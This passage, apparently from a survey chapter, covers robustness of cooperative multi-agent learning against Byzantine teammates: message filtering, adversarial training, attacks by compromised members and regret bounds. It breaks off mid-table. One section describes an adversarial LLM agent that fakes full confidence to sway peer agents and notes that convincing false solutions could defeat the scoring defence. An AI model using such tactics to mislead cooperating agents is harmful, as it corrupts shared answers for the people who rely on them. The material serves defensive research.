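An agent may also have direct evidence about a message. If a teammate reports a target in a place the agent has just searched, the agent has good reason to doubt the report, even if several other messages agree with it. In *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) use such evidence to decide how much weight to give each message.

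Each agent first scores its possible actions from its own observations and memory. Every message $m_j$ then adds its own scores, multiplied by a reliability weight between 0 and 1:

$$v = v_{\text{own}} + \sum_j w(m_j)\,v(m_j)$$

The agent turns the total scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose its own scores are 1 for left and 0 for right, and a false message adds 0 to left and 3 to right. The message raises the probability of going right from 27% to 88% at full weight, but only to 33% at a weight of 0.1.

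A separate neural network estimates the weights. To train it, Yu and colleagues replaced a third of the messages with random ones and another third with ones designed to mislead. They labelled a message reliable if it favoured the action the agent would most likely have chosen without an attack. The label therefore measures usefulness rather than honesty, so an altered message can count as reliable and a true one as unreliable.

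The method sets no limit on the share of false messages. The attacker alters each message with some probability $p$, so false messages can be in the majority by chance. With four incoming messages and $p = 0.3$, at least half are false about 35% of the time, which would break the assumption behind the voting certificate. Yu and colleagues report that the method performed better than a message ensemble, adversarial training and an undefended method in three tasks with five agents.

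This method provides no certificate, and its weights are only as accurate as the estimator. The estimator has the most evidence when a message concerns something the agent has already seen. But agents communicate mainly to learn about what they haven't seen, and an attacker who knows this can lie about unexplored places.

### Depending less on any one sender

Training agents to depend less on particular teammates can also reduce the damage a lie does. In *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined systems in which agents learn whom to communicate with. In one of them, T2MAC, 30% of the channels carried nearly 70% of the communication.

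Ma and colleagues' method, DMAC, trains an adversary to find and block the most important communication channels. The adversary's reward rises when the team's reward falls, but drops with each channel it blocks, which discourages it from blocking them all. The team then retrains under these disruptions and learns to use other channels. Ma and colleagues report that, against a learned attack in four tasks, DMAC improved robustness over two other defences by 47.9% to 81.9% for T2MAC and by 54.4% to 99.0% for a second system, I2C. Performance without an attack was also better with DMAC than with either alternative.

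During training, the adversary chooses how many channels to block, so the method doesn't assume a fixed share of bad messages. But the adversary blocks messages instead of falsifying them, so an agent that has learned to manage without a teammate's message may still act on a false one. Spreading communication more widely helps because agents then receive more true messages to weigh against one sender's lie.

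Power regularisation extends the idea beyond messages. It adds a training penalty based on how much any single teammate could lower an agent's reward. This can make a team less efficient when nobody is malicious, since the best division of labour may depend heavily on one member.

### Language models that check one another's answers

Language-model agents that exchange answers to a maths problem have an advantage over the robots. A robot can't check a teammate's private reward, but a language model can read a proposed solution and judge whether it is correct. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* uses this in a method called self-anchored consensus:

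1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer between 0 and 1.
2. It exchanges answers with its neighbours and scores theirs itself.
3. Among the answers that score below its own, it discards up to F of the lowest.
4. It writes a new answer after reading the remaining ones and their scores. It can also keep its old one.

The agents repeat the exchange for a set number of rounds, six in the experiments. Scoring and rewriting each take one call per round, so a team of seven makes 91 calls to its language models, compared with seven if each agent answered once.

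The method assumes that each reliable agent has at most F Byzantine neighbours, including honest agents that make mistakes. It requires an (F + 1)-robust network, whereas trimming requires a (2F + 1)-robust one. Trimming discards up to 2F numbers because an extreme number can be too high or too low, but this method discards at most F answers because only a low score counts against an answer. A fully connected team of seven can therefore have F = 3, so that half of an agent's neighbours may be unreliable, while trimming would need a team of thirteen for the same F.

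When a reliable agent scores and filters answers, every answer it keeps has a score at least as high as the lowest it gave to an answer from any reliable agent, itself included. This does not guarantee that the remaining answers are true, because the filter keeps a false answer if the agent gives it a high score.

The experiments compared the method with CP-WBFT, in which agents report their own confidence and the most confident answers carry the most influence. The adversary always claimed complete confidence. Most teams had four strong agents, two weaker ones and one adversary, while the HMMT-25 team had four strong agents and three adversaries. These are the results for fully connected teams:

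| Test | Strong agents' accuracy with CP-WBFT: before, after | Strong agents' accuracy with self-anchored consensus: before, after | Honest majority's accuracy with self-anchored consensus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 problems from MATH | 81%, 50% | 81%, 78% | 78% |
| 30 commonsense questions | 85%, 17% | 83%, 82% | 83% |
| MATH-500 | 68%, 47% | 68%, 72% | 75% |
| AIME 2025 | 78%, 0% | 74%, 67% | 77% |
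| HMMT-25 | 100%, 10% | 100%, 93% | 93% |

Self-anchored consensus prevented the collapse that false confidence caused in CP-WBFT. This is partly because self-anchored consensus ignores reported confidence, so the attack exploited a weakness that only CP-WBFT has.

In four of the five tests, the strong agents were less accurate after the exchange than when they had answered alone, although some of these tests are small enough for a few questions to explain the drop. On HMMT-25, the strong agents, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, had answered every question correctly before the exchange. The clearest benefit was on MATH-500, where the weaker agents improved from 42% to 55% and the strong agents also improved.

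The method depends on agents that can recognise a correct answer. An overconfident agent may score its own wrong answer highly and discard the correct ones it receives. The tests also used a fairly easy adversary, which returned answers from a weak model and did not try to earn high scores. An adversary that wrote convincing but false solutions would attack the scoring directly, and a better-connected network would offer little protection if several honest agents used the same model and made the same mistake.

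## Damage done through actions in the shared environment

Even if the other four robots could spot every false message, robot 5 could still stand in a doorway that they need.

### The adversary as part of the environment

The next state depends on everyone's actions, so the cooperative agents control only part of what happens. Write $a^+$ for their joint action and $a^-$ for the adversary's action. Suppose the adversary follows a stationary policy $\pi^-$, meaning one that doesn't change over time, and acts without seeing what the others are about to do. The cooperative agents then face the transition probabilities

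$$P_{\pi^-}(s'\mid s,a^+) = \sum_{a^-}\pi^-(a^-\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a^+,a^-).$$

Each term takes one possible action of the adversary and multiplies the chance that it leads to state $s'$ by the chance that the adversary chooses it. The sum is therefore an average over the adversary's actions. Agent $i$'s expected reward is an average of the same kind:

$$r^i_{\pi^-}(s,a^+) = \sum_{a^-}\pi^-(a^-\mid s)\,r^i(s,a^+,a^-).$$

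Suppose robot 1 wants to go through the doorway, and robot 5 blocks it at random in 30% of steps. Robot 1 gets through 95% of the time when the doorway is clear, because its wheels sometimes slip, and never when robot 5 is in the way. Its overall chance of getting through is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0 = 66.5%. It could have the same chance if robot 5 were absent and the doorway were more slippery. In the consensus-based method, robot 1 also sees everyone's actions, so it can tell afterwards why it failed. But it has to choose its own action before it knows what robot 5 will do, so its chance of success when it chooses is still 66.5%.

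A message filter can't help here because the damage doesn't come through messages. Discarding a neighbour's false parameters brings a robot's estimate closer to the truth, but a failed attempt to get through the doorway is a true observation. If robot 1 discarded its failures against robot 5 as outliers, its estimated success rate would return to 95%, and it would keep trying a doorway that is often blocked.

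If the adversary sees the team's plan first, like the insider in Sun and Wang's model, its probabilities can also depend on $a^+$. Sun and Wang prove that, for a given state and plan, such an attacker can produce exactly the weighted averages of the outcomes of its individual actions. A single action always achieves the worst of these averages, so an insider never needs to randomise to do the most harm. The team sees its true rewards and states throughout, but the attacker has chosen their probabilities.

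### A choice between two options

For example, in a team of two, a cooperative agent chooses between option A, which needs its teammate's help, and option B, which doesn't.

| | Teammate helps | Teammate obstructs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Option A | 10 | 0 |
| Option B | 4 | 4 |

Without an attack, the team can get at most 10. Against a teammate that always obstructs, it can get at most 4, and it gets 0 if it keeps choosing option A because that was the right choice in training.

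Perfect message filtering changes none of these figures. The teammate may not have sent any messages. If it falsely promised to help, detecting the lie could lead the agent to choose B, but the agent would still get only 4.

When the reward drops from 10 to 0, the cooperative agent can recover 4 points by switching to B, but none of its policies can recover the other 6. If the teammate obstructs with probability $q$, option A yields $10(1-q)$ points on average, so the agent should switch to B once $q$ exceeds 0.6.

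Switching also takes time. Suppose the agent's estimate for A starts at 10 and moves a tenth of the way towards each new result. The estimate falls below 4 only after nine obstructed attempts, so the agent earns 36 fewer points than if it had switched immediately.

Most experiments on harmful actions train a team, freeze its policies and then introduce the attacker. In the example, this would measure how far the return falls when the team keeps to A. These experiments usually can't show how much of the loss the team could have recovered by changing its behaviour.

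### Turning one member against the team

An early demonstration used the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of video game battles in which each agent controls one unit and the team fights an army run by the game. In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) attacked a single agent by altering its observations. They used reinforcement learning to find actions that would hurt the team, then calculated changes to the agent's observations that would make it take those actions. The team's reward fell from 20 to 9.4, and its win rate fell from 98.9% to 0%.

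Only one agent received false data. Its teammates' observations were accurate, but they lost the battles because of what that agent did. Checking messages between agents would not have helped them, although protecting that agent's sensors might have.

The attack requires a lot of access, because the attacker has to know the agent's neural network and control what it observes. Later work on altered observations relaxed the first requirement. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* covers 22 tasks. In several of them, an attack called Misalign matched or outperformed attacks that imitate the victims' policies, while using less information. The attack in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), again in StarCraft, misled one unit in a team of five and lowered the team's reward and win rate more than several earlier methods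 did.

A malicious member can harm its teammates without tampering with their observations. In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) gave an attacker control of one team member, which could harm the others only through its own actions. The attacker didn't know its teammates' networks or rewards. It could see the full state during training, but only its own observations during the attack.

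Because the teammates' policies were frozen, the attacker could treat them as part of *its* environment and train against them with ordinary reinforcement learning. Li, Guo and colleagues added two networks to this. One predicts each teammate's next action. The other learns which action each teammate should take for the team to fail as badly as possible. The attacker's reward becomes

$$r^{\text{AMI}}_t = r^\alpha_t + \lambda I_t,$$

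where $r^\alpha_t$ is its reward for harming the team, $I_t$ measures how close the teammates' predicted actions are to those harmful targets, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this bonus.

An attacker rewarded for mutual information, a standard measure of how strongly two agents' actions are related, can increase it by adapting its behaviour to its teammates', which doesn't mislead them. In Li, Guo and colleagues' tests, this simpler bonus often made the attack weaker than no bonus did.

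The full method did more damage than the rival attacks in 10 of 12 simulated tasks. In one StarCraft battle of ten units against eleven, the attacker drew some of its nine teammates off course, so they arrived in two groups. The first group met the enemy's full force while the second was still on its way. The teammates also fired at different enemies instead of concentrating on one at a time.

Li, Guo and colleagues then tested the attack on ten small real robots that had learned in simulation to gather in one place. They ran each attack ten times, and theirs kept the robots further apart than any rival attack did, a statistically significant difference. Under the rival attacks, the attacking robot moved away and the other nine gathered as usual, whereas under the new attack one of the nine joined the attacker. The effect can therefore carry over from simulation to real robots, although the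 attacker misled only one of them.

### Losing an ally or gaining an enemy

Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) object in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the team in such experiments also loses the help of the member that turns against it, and that this loss alone may cause the failure. In their tests, just making one agent act at random severely increased the failure rate.

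The objection applies to the total damage but not to the comparison between attacks. All the attacks in the 2023 study took over the same agent, so the loss of an ally can't explain why one did more harm than another. That loss may still explain most of the harm the attacks had in common. In the option example, if A needs its teammate's help, a teammate that leaves reduces A's payoff to 0, just as one that obstructs on purpose does.

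Peng and colleagues avoid the problem by attacking from outside the team. They add neutral agents, such as other cars on the road, which share the victims' environment but take no part in their task. In StarCraft, the neutral units do no direct damage to the victims' army. The victims first learn their task while the neutral agents behave at random. Peng and colleagues then freeze the victims' policies and train some of the neutral agents to make the victims fail.

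These attackers don't know the victims' rewards and see only part of the environment. They find out only at the end of each episode whether the victims succeeded. A neural network with a memory estimates how much each step contributed to that outcome, which gives the attackers feedback on each step. The table gives the share of episodes in which the victims succeeded.

| Task | Victims | No attack | Under attack |
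| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StarCraft, one soldier against one | 1 | 100% | 4% |
| StarCraft, one large unit against 30 small ones | 1 | 100% | 10% |
| StarCraft, eight soldiers against eight | 8 | 95% | 8% |
| StarCraft, mixed army of ten against ten | 10 | 96% | 0% |
| Driving on a highway | 3 | 100% | 12% |
| Crossing an intersection | 1 | 72% | 28% |

The victims lost no ally here, so the attackers' behaviour must have caused the damage. Expelling the attackers from the team or blocking their messages wouldn't help, because they were never members and sent no messages.

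The driving test was demanding, with three attacking cars against one or three victims. In StarCraft, adding attackers generally made the attack more effective, and harder tasks took less training to attack. Training two attackers in the battle of eight against eight still took 2 million episodes, compared with 18 million using an older way of rewarding them. Few real attackers could practise that often against a team whose policies never changed, unless they had a good simulation of it.

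Peng and colleagues also tested CAMP, a defence that protects an agent against altered observations. In the one-against-one soldier battle, the success rate under attack was 6% with CAMP and 4% without it. CAMP could do little there because the soldier's observations were already correct. It helped somewhat more at the intersection, raising the success rate under attack from 28% to 44%.

Retraining the victims against a fixed set of attackers is one of the few tests of how much damage a team can undo. In one StarCraft task, it raised the success rate under attack from 0% to 80%. The rate without an attack had been 95% before retraining, so most of the loss came from the victims keeping to their old policy. But the retrained team won only 35% of battles when nobody attacked it. Robust training often lowers performance without an attack, though rarely by this much.

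### Part-time obstruction and lasting damage

An adversary may also obstruct the team only some of the time. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran more than 82,620 experiments on robot hands, drones, traffic signals and power grids. In their tests of harmful actions, an affected agent follows the policy

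$$\varepsilon\,\hat\pi + (1-\varepsilon)\,\pi,$$

where $\pi$ is its normal policy and $\hat\pi$ is random, greedily harmful or trained to do as much harm as possible. They set $\varepsilon$ to 0.2 when one agent was affected and to 0.1 when all of them were.

This is much milder than what a Byzantine agent can do. In the option example, the agent should keep choosing A if its teammate obstructs only 20% of the time. If the teammate always obstructs, A earns no reward, so a good result in this test is weak evidence that the agent can handle that case.

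Li, Mao and colleagues found that teams that cooperated better tended to withstand mild disturbances better, but the link weakened as the disturbances grew. Resistance to one kind of disturbance didn't reliably carry over to another. For example, a team that coped with slightly noisy actions by every agent could still fail when a single agent had noisy observations.

They also measured resilience, which is how well a team performs once the disturbance has stopped but its effects remain. Each test starts from a state the disturbance produced, such as a power grid that has already lost stability. An adversary's actions can keep hurting the team's performance after it stops acting, even if every agent's policy and critic are sound. A team that performs well during a disturbance may still recover poorly, because it rarely encountered the states that follow one in training.

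### What makes a team exposed

The harm an adversary can do depends on how much its actions affect the others. If $P(s'\mid s,a^+,a^-)$ and the cooperative agents' rewards are the same for every $a^-$, the averages don't depend on the adversary's policy, and its actions are harmless. If the adversary can lower a teammate's reward by at most $\Delta$ per step and can't affect where that teammate can go, the teammate's discounted return falls by at most $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$. In the 2021 grid experiment, where robots affected one another only through collisions, $\Delta$ was 1.

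Tight coupling makes the damage accumulate. Suppose a task requires 50 successful steps in a row, and each step succeeds 99% of the time. The team then completes the task 61% of the time. If an adversary spoils one step in eleven, each step succeeds only 90% of the time, and the team completes the task 0.5% of the time.

Traffic signals affect one another through the cars that pass from one junction to the next. One of the attacks in *BARD-MARL* makes a compromised signal always show one phase, and another makes several compromised signals aim for the same phase. Even neighbouring controllers that count their queues perfectly may then have to deal with too many cars from one direction.

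**Scarce resources** give an adversary another way to harm its team, because whatever it takes is unavailable to the others. In *Learning to Contest*, Savcı (2026) studies six agents that share one unit of a resource at each step. Each agent either claims the unit or yields. A single claimant gets all of it. If $m \ge 2$ agents claim it, each receives $(1-c)/m$, and the fraction $c$ is wasted. If nobody claims it, the agent that has received the least so far gets it.

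Agents trained to be fair and efficient learned to yield, so that each unit of the shared resource went to the agent that needed it most. Because the others yielded, a selfish agent in the tests was able to take every unit, six times its fair share. This worked even though all the agents could see how much each agent had received and how often each had claimed.

The other agents can respond by claiming units too. If one of them contests a unit, that agent's share rises from 0 to $(1-c)/2$, and the selfish agent's share falls from 1 to the same amount. With $c = 0.5$, each gets a quarter of the unit and half is lost. If all five contest every unit for 100 steps, they receive 41.7 units between them, compared with 83.3 in an honest team. With $c = 0.9$, they receive 8.3. With $c = 1$, contesting destroys the whole unit, so they can deprive the selfish agent but gain nothing. How much the team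 can recover depends on the rules for sharing the resource.

Savcı found that one learning method led agents to contest all the time. This left a selfish agent no advantage, but at $c = 0.9$ it wasted 90% of the resource even in an honest team.

**Tasks that need every member** fail if any one of them refuses to take part. For example, ten robots can't all gather in one place if one drives away. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes how this disrupts training in which cooperative agents search for one another's weaknesses. The agents have an incentive to sabotage the task, so none of them can complete it and learning stops.

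Spare members can prevent a single member from blocking a task, but a team needs more of them to cope with an adversary than with a breakdown. Suppose a box moves only if the net forward force is at least that of four robots. A team of five can still move it if one robot breaks down. If one pushes backwards instead, the net force is only that of three robots, so the team needs a sixth.

The spare members also have to be free to step in. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that teams can learn to counter attacks on one agent at a time, for example by healing the agent or moving to guard it. The wolfpack attack hits one agent first and then the teammates that respond, so the learned response no longer works. A single compromised member can't carry out this attack by itself, because the attacker has to be able to reach several agents.

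## Why defence is hard when the others' policies are unknown

A robot can filter messages without knowing how its neighbours behave, but it seems to need that knowledge to cope with their harmful actions. Figura and colleagues remark briefly that resilience to attacks on control policies is difficult in their setting because the agents don't know one another's policies.

If an opponent's behaviour depends only on the current state and never changes, not knowing its policy does little more than slow the team down. Suppose robot 5 blocks the doorway at random in 30% of steps and never changes this behaviour. Robot 1 doesn't need to know that figure, because it can count how often it gets through and compare the doorway with other routes.

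Defence is harder when robot 1 must also find out whether robot 5 is malicious, and when robot 5 changes its behaviour or reacts to what its teammates did earlier. The team may also never observe the attack it needs to prepare for, a difficulty that has little to do with policies.

### Telling sabotage from ordinary behaviour

To accuse robot 5 of misbehaving, robot 1 needs some idea of what a cooperative robot 5 would do. Robot 1 sees every action robot 5 takes, but in Figura and colleagues' algorithm a cooperative policy gives every action a positive probability in every state, because the robots have to explore. A robot that steps into the doorway at a bad moment may just be exploring. No single action proves that it has departed from the algorithm, so robot 1 has to count how often robot 5 takes each action.

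Suppose that, in a certain state, a cooperative robot would enter the doorway 50% of the time and a saboteur 60% of the time. Robot 1 wants at most a 5% chance of accusing a cooperative robot and at most a 5% chance of missing a saboteur. The number of visits it needs is about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\left(\sqrt{0.5\times 0.5}+\sqrt{0.6\times 0.4}\right)}{0.6-0.5}\right)^2 \approx 265.$$

The square roots measure how much a single observation varies under each policy. The factor 1.645 comes from the normal approximation, in which 5% of results lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. The number of visits needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so telling 50% from 51% takes about 27,000 visits.

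These figures are for one state. Figura and colleagues' training runs lasted 200,000 steps, so most of the grid's 60 million states never came up.

Robot 1 could pool its observations, for example by recording only robot 5's position. That leaves 36 cells, and 265 visits to each would take at least 9,540 steps, which is feasible. But pooling helps a selective saboteur. Suppose robot 5 enters the doorway half the time, as a cooperative robot would, but always enters when robot 2 is approaching. If robot 2 is approaching on 2% of those visits, robot 5's overall frequency rises from 50% to 51%, and robot 1 needs 27,000 visits to detect the change. If robot 1 looked only at visits when robot 2 was approaching, five would be fairly convincing, since a cooperative robot would enter all five times only 3% of the time. But robot 1 doesn't know in advance which situations to look at. If it tests 1,000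 of them separately, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it should expect about 50 false alarms for every cooperative robot.

The calculation also makes robot 1's task easier by assuming that it knows the cooperative frequency is 50%. In practice, the right behaviour for robot 5 depends on the rewards of all five robots, which are private. If robot 5 parks in the doorway, it may be doing so because its target is there. Robot 1 can try to infer robot 5's reward from its messages, as the projection method does, but robot 5 can send false parameters that indicate a target in the doorway, so that its messages are consistent with its actions.

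Even if every reward were public, there might be no single correct policy to compare robot 5's policy with. The actor-critic method reaches a local optimum at best, and two honest training runs may reach different ones. Cooperative policies also change while the robots learn, so by the time robot 1 has collected 265 observations, the early ones may reflect a policy that robot 5 no longer follows, even if it is honest.

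### An adversary that keeps changing

Robot 1 can work around robot 5 without deciding whether it is malicious. It can treat robot 5 as part of the environment and learn from the results. But this works only if the results of past attempts help predict the result of the next one.

Suppose robot 1 has to get through one of two doors. It estimates how likely each door is to be open and always tries the one with the higher estimate. Robot 5 sees the same outcomes, works out which door robot 1 will try next, and blocks it. Each failure lowers the estimate for that door, so robot 1 switches to the other and fails again. It never gets through, although each door is open about half the time and choosing by coin toss would have worked on half of its attempts.

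Figura and colleagues rule this out in their convergence proof by assuming that Byzantine policies change slowly and eventually settle. Because the changes are slow, they can treat all the policies as fixed while the critics and reward models converge, and then study the policies separately. Once the Byzantine policies settle, the cooperative agents' objective settles too, so their policies have a definite target to converge towards. Without this assumption, as they acknowledge, the team is looking for a locally optimal policy in an environment that keeps changing.

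The speed limit is fairly strict, because the adversary's change per round has to become negligible compared with the critics' steps as both shrink. The simulation by Zhang and colleagues uses a step size of $1/t^{0.65}$, which is about 0.011 after 1,000 rounds. A robot that switches from always keeping clear to always blocking changes its action probabilities by 1 in a single round.

Figura and colleagues defend the assumption with two points. First, an adversary that keeps changing its policy doesn't alter the cooperative agents' goal, even if those agents never converge. This is true, but it gives no assurance about their results. Second, the agents could potentially identify an adversary by monitoring one another's policies, so the assumption shouldn't count as an obstacle. This can be read as saying that an adversary must either reveal itself by continuing to change or settle on a policy,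 in which case the theorem applies.

The second reply is plausible for large, sudden changes in states that the team visits often. It is much weaker for small changes, rare states or slow drift, where the visit counts above apply. Honest robots also change their policies while learning, so change alone isn't evidence of malice. Figura and colleagues don't propose a monitoring method, and elsewhere in the paper they assume the team can't identify Byzantine agents during training.

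The dilemma leaves out an adversary that cooperates throughout training, which fully satisfies the assumption, and starts to obstruct its teammates once they have stopped learning.

### When the best response is out of reach

The team could give up on judging robot 5 and only try to respond as well as possible to whatever it does. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) shows when a learner can do this in a two-player game. The learner can stand for all the cooperative agents together, and the opponent for the adversary. A decentralised team can't do better than a single controller that sees everything its members see, so anything impossible for the learner is also impossible for the team.

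The game lasts $K$ episodes of $L$ steps each. In episode $k$, the learner follows policy $\mu_k$ and the opponent follows $\nu_k$. Writing $V(\mu,\nu)$ for the learner's expected return in one episode, the learner's regret is

$$\max_{\mu}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[V(\mu,\nu_k)-V(\mu_k,\nu_k)\right].$$

Regret is the gap between the learner's score and the score of the best single policy it could have followed throughout, chosen in hindsight from a set of comparison policies. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock in the first 500 games and paper in the next 500. Playing paper every time would have won the first 500 games and drawn the rest. Choosing at random is the safe strategy, but it only breaks even on average, so its expected regret is 500, counting one point per win.

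If regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes $K$, the learner's average loss per episode relative to the comparison policy never shrinks. If regret grows as $\sqrt K$, 100 times as many episodes produce only ten times the regret, so the average loss per episode falls towards zero.

In the usual setting, the learner, like the robots, sees the opponent's actions but not its policy. Liu and colleagues prove that the regret can then be of order $\min\{K, 2^L\}$, even in a game with a handful of states and an opponent that follows one fixed policy. The opponent only needs to be able to base its actions on everything that has happened so far in the episode.

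A door with a secret code shows how this can happen. Robot 1 makes 20 moves, each left or right, and robot 5 then opens the door only if they match its code. Nothing in the state shows whether the moves so far are correct. There are $2^{20}$ possible codes, about a million, and each failure rules out just one. In 10,000 episodes, robot 1 has less than a 1% chance of finding the code, although a policy that made the right 20 moves would get through every time.

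Liu and colleagues' own proof is more general. They show that an opponent with a memory can reproduce any task that has a hidden state, because its action at every second step can determine what the learner sees next. Learning such tasks can require exponentially many attempts, so learning to play against such an opponent can too.

The same kind of lower bound, divided by $L$, holds even for an opponent that draws one of $L$ memoryless policies at random at the start of each episode. The learner could deal with any one of those policies if the opponent always used it, but it doesn't know which one it is facing.

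The problem is much easier if the learner sees the opponent's policy after each episode. In the code example, one revealed policy would give away the whole code. Liu and colleagues' algorithm keeps a weight for every comparison policy. After each episode, it uses a model of the environment, which it learns as it plays, to calculate how well each comparison policy would have done against the opponent's revealed policy. It then raises the weights of those that would have done well and draws its next policy according to the weights. With $S$ states and $M$ joint actions, its regret against the best memoryless policy is at most about $\sqrt{L^4S^2MK}$, however the opponent behaves.

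| What the learner sees | Opponent | Comparison policies | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actions only | One fixed policy with memory | Memoryless | Up to $2^L$ episodes' worth |
| Actions only | Random choice among $L$ memoryless policies | Memoryless | Up to $2^L/L$ episodes' worth |
| Policy after each episode | Any policy | Memoryless | About $\sqrt K$ |
| Policy after each episode | A small set of policies | All, including those with memory | About $\sqrt K$ |
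| Policy after each episode | $2^L$ memoryless policies | All, including those with memory | Up to $2^L$ episodes' worth |

The regret in the last row is less alarming than it looks, because it is measured against a policy that effectively knows the opponent's final actions in advance. In Liu and colleagues' example, the learner scores a point if its final action matches the opponent's. The opponent chooses all its actions by tossing coins, so no learner can expect to score more than half the time. With 20 steps, the opponent's first 19 actions form one of 524,288 patterns, so hardly any pattern occurs twice in 10,000 episodes. A comparison policy that has memorised which final action followed each pattern therefore scores almost every time.

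Computation imposes a more serious limit. Liu and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can keep regret growing more slowly than $K$ in general, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. This holds even if the learner knows the game, its regret is measured only against memoryless policies, and the opponent picks from a small known set of memoryless policies and reveals each one after using it. So seeing the opponent's policies can make up for a lack of data, but the learner may still need too much computation.

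How far these results apply to a hostile teammate is debatable. An adversary that only wanted to do harm would never open the door, so no policy could get through and the regret would be zero. The exponential lower bounds require an opponent that would reward the right behaviour but conceals what that behaviour is. They show that no method can guarantee the best response to every opponent, but they don't show that saboteurs will typically be this hard to learn about. They also don't apply when a team aims only for the return it could guarantee against the worst opponent, for which efficient learning methods exist.

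Figura and colleagues assume that a Byzantine policy chooses its action probabilities from the current state alone, without memory, and that it eventually stops changing. These assumptions exclude both kinds of opponent that make learning with visible actions exponentially hard. Against a fixed memoryless opponent, as Liu and colleagues point out, the game reduces to an ordinary single-agent learning problem.

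### Opponents that react to what the team has done

Liu and colleagues calculate regret with the opponent's policies held fixed, even when the learner's behaviour provoked those policies. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024) argue in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* that this is the wrong comparison when the opponent adapts.

The earlier example shows the difference. An agent chooses between option A, which gives a reward of 10 with a teammate's help and 0 without it, and option B, which always gives 4. Suppose the teammate obstructs in the first episode, and after that helps only if the agent chose A in the previous one. An agent that always chooses B earns 400 in 100 episodes. Its teammate obstructs every time, and with that behaviour held fixed, A would have earned nothing, so the ordinary regret is zero. But if the agent had always chosen A, it would have earned 0 in the first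 episode and 10 in each of the other 99, for a total of 990.

Policy regret counts this missing 590. It lets the opponent respond to the comparison policy as well:

$$\max_{\pi}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[V\big(\pi, f_k(\pi,\dots,\pi)\big)-V\big(\pi_k, f_k(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k)\big)\right]$$

Here $f_k$ is the opponent's rule for choosing its policy in episode $k$, given all the policies the learner has followed up to and including that episode.

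Nguyen-Tang and Arora show that low policy regret is impossible in general. An opponent that never forgets can make its behaviour in every later episode depend on the learner's first choice. For example, robot 5 might keep a door open in later episodes only if robot 1 first went left, or only if it first went right. Robot 1 has to make its first move before it can know which rule robot 5 follows, so half the time it chooses wrong, and nothing it does later can reopen the door.

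Limiting the opponent's memory isn't enough. An opponent that ignores the learner's past can still force an exponential number of episodes if it changes its policies on an arbitrary schedule. Fixing its response rule as well doesn't solve the problem. If the rule depends only on the learner's current policy but is otherwise arbitrary, the learner may have to try its own policies one by one, as with the secret code. With two actions, five states and four steps, there are $2^{20}$ deterministic policies.

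The positive result also requires the opponent to respond similarly to similar policies, an assumption Nguyen-Tang and Arora call consistency. If the opponent also has limited memory and a fixed response rule, their algorithms achieve policy regret that grows as the square root of the number of episodes. Consistency seems reasonable for citizens responding to a tax, one of the paper's motivating examples. It is a risky assumption about a saboteur, which can choose to react sharply to one detail of the team's behaviour.

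### When the attack never appears in the data

Suppose the teammate has always helped, and the agent has chosen option A and earned 10 every time. The agent has no evidence that anything is wrong, but if the teammate is malicious and dormant, the agent could lose everything.

Sun and Wang give an exact account of this exposure for their model, in which compromised members secretly overwrite their part of the team's plan. Writing $v^\star$ for the best guarantee, $W(\pi_k)$ for what the policy in episode $k$ guarantees and $m_k$ for its expected return under the attack that actually took place, they split the security regret into two parts:

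$$\underbrace{\sum_{k}\left[v^\star-W(\pi_k)\right]}_{\text{security regret}}=\underbrace{\sum_{k}\left[v^\star-m_k\right]}_{\text{return regret}}+\underbrace{\sum_{k}\left[m_k-W(\pi_k)\right]}_{\text{response gap}}$$

The identity holds because $m_k$ cancels out. Of its two parts, return regret depends on how well the team did, and the response gap measures how much worse the attacker could have made things. The gap can't be negative, because the actual attack is among those considered in the worst case.

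For the agent with the dormant teammate, the best guarantee is 4, from option B. Option A guarantees 0 but returned 10. In each episode, the security regret is 4 − 0 = 4, the return regret is 4 − 10 = −6, and the response gap is 10 − 0 = 10. The security regret is the sum of the other two. The agent sees returns 6 points above the best guarantee but cannot see the response gap of 10.

If the team knew which members were compromised and how the environment responds to every joint action, it could calculate the best guarantee by working backwards from the last step:

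$$V_h(s)=\max_{a}\ \min_{u}\ \mathbb E\left[R+V_{h+1}(S')\right]$$

Here $V_h(s)$ is the return the team can guarantee from state $s$ at step $h$, $a$ is its planned joint action, and $u$ is the replacement that the compromised members make after seeing the plan. The expectation is over the reward $R$ and the next state $S'$. Sun and Wang prove that this calculation is exact, even if the attackers randomise and base their choices on the whole history. The attackers can interfere any number of times, so their choice at one step doesn't limit what they can do at other steps.

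A learning team can't do this calculation, because it doesn't know who is compromised or how the environment behaves. Existing methods for learning robust policies usually start from samples of an undisturbed environment and allow for a known margin of error around them. In Sun and Wang's model, the team has no such samples, because each outcome reflects both the environment and a replacement that the team didn't see, and the team can't separate the two.

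The problem would remain even if the team knew who was compromised. Sun and Wang prove this with two one-step games. In an illustrative version, Robot 1 takes the left or the right door, and the team scores 1 if it gets through. Robot 2 is compromised, and everyone may know this. Robot 2 can block only the right door in the first game and only the left door in the second.

| Robot 1's choice | Robot 2 keeps clear | Robot 2 attacks, first game | Robot 2 attacks, second game |
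| --- | --- | --- | --- |
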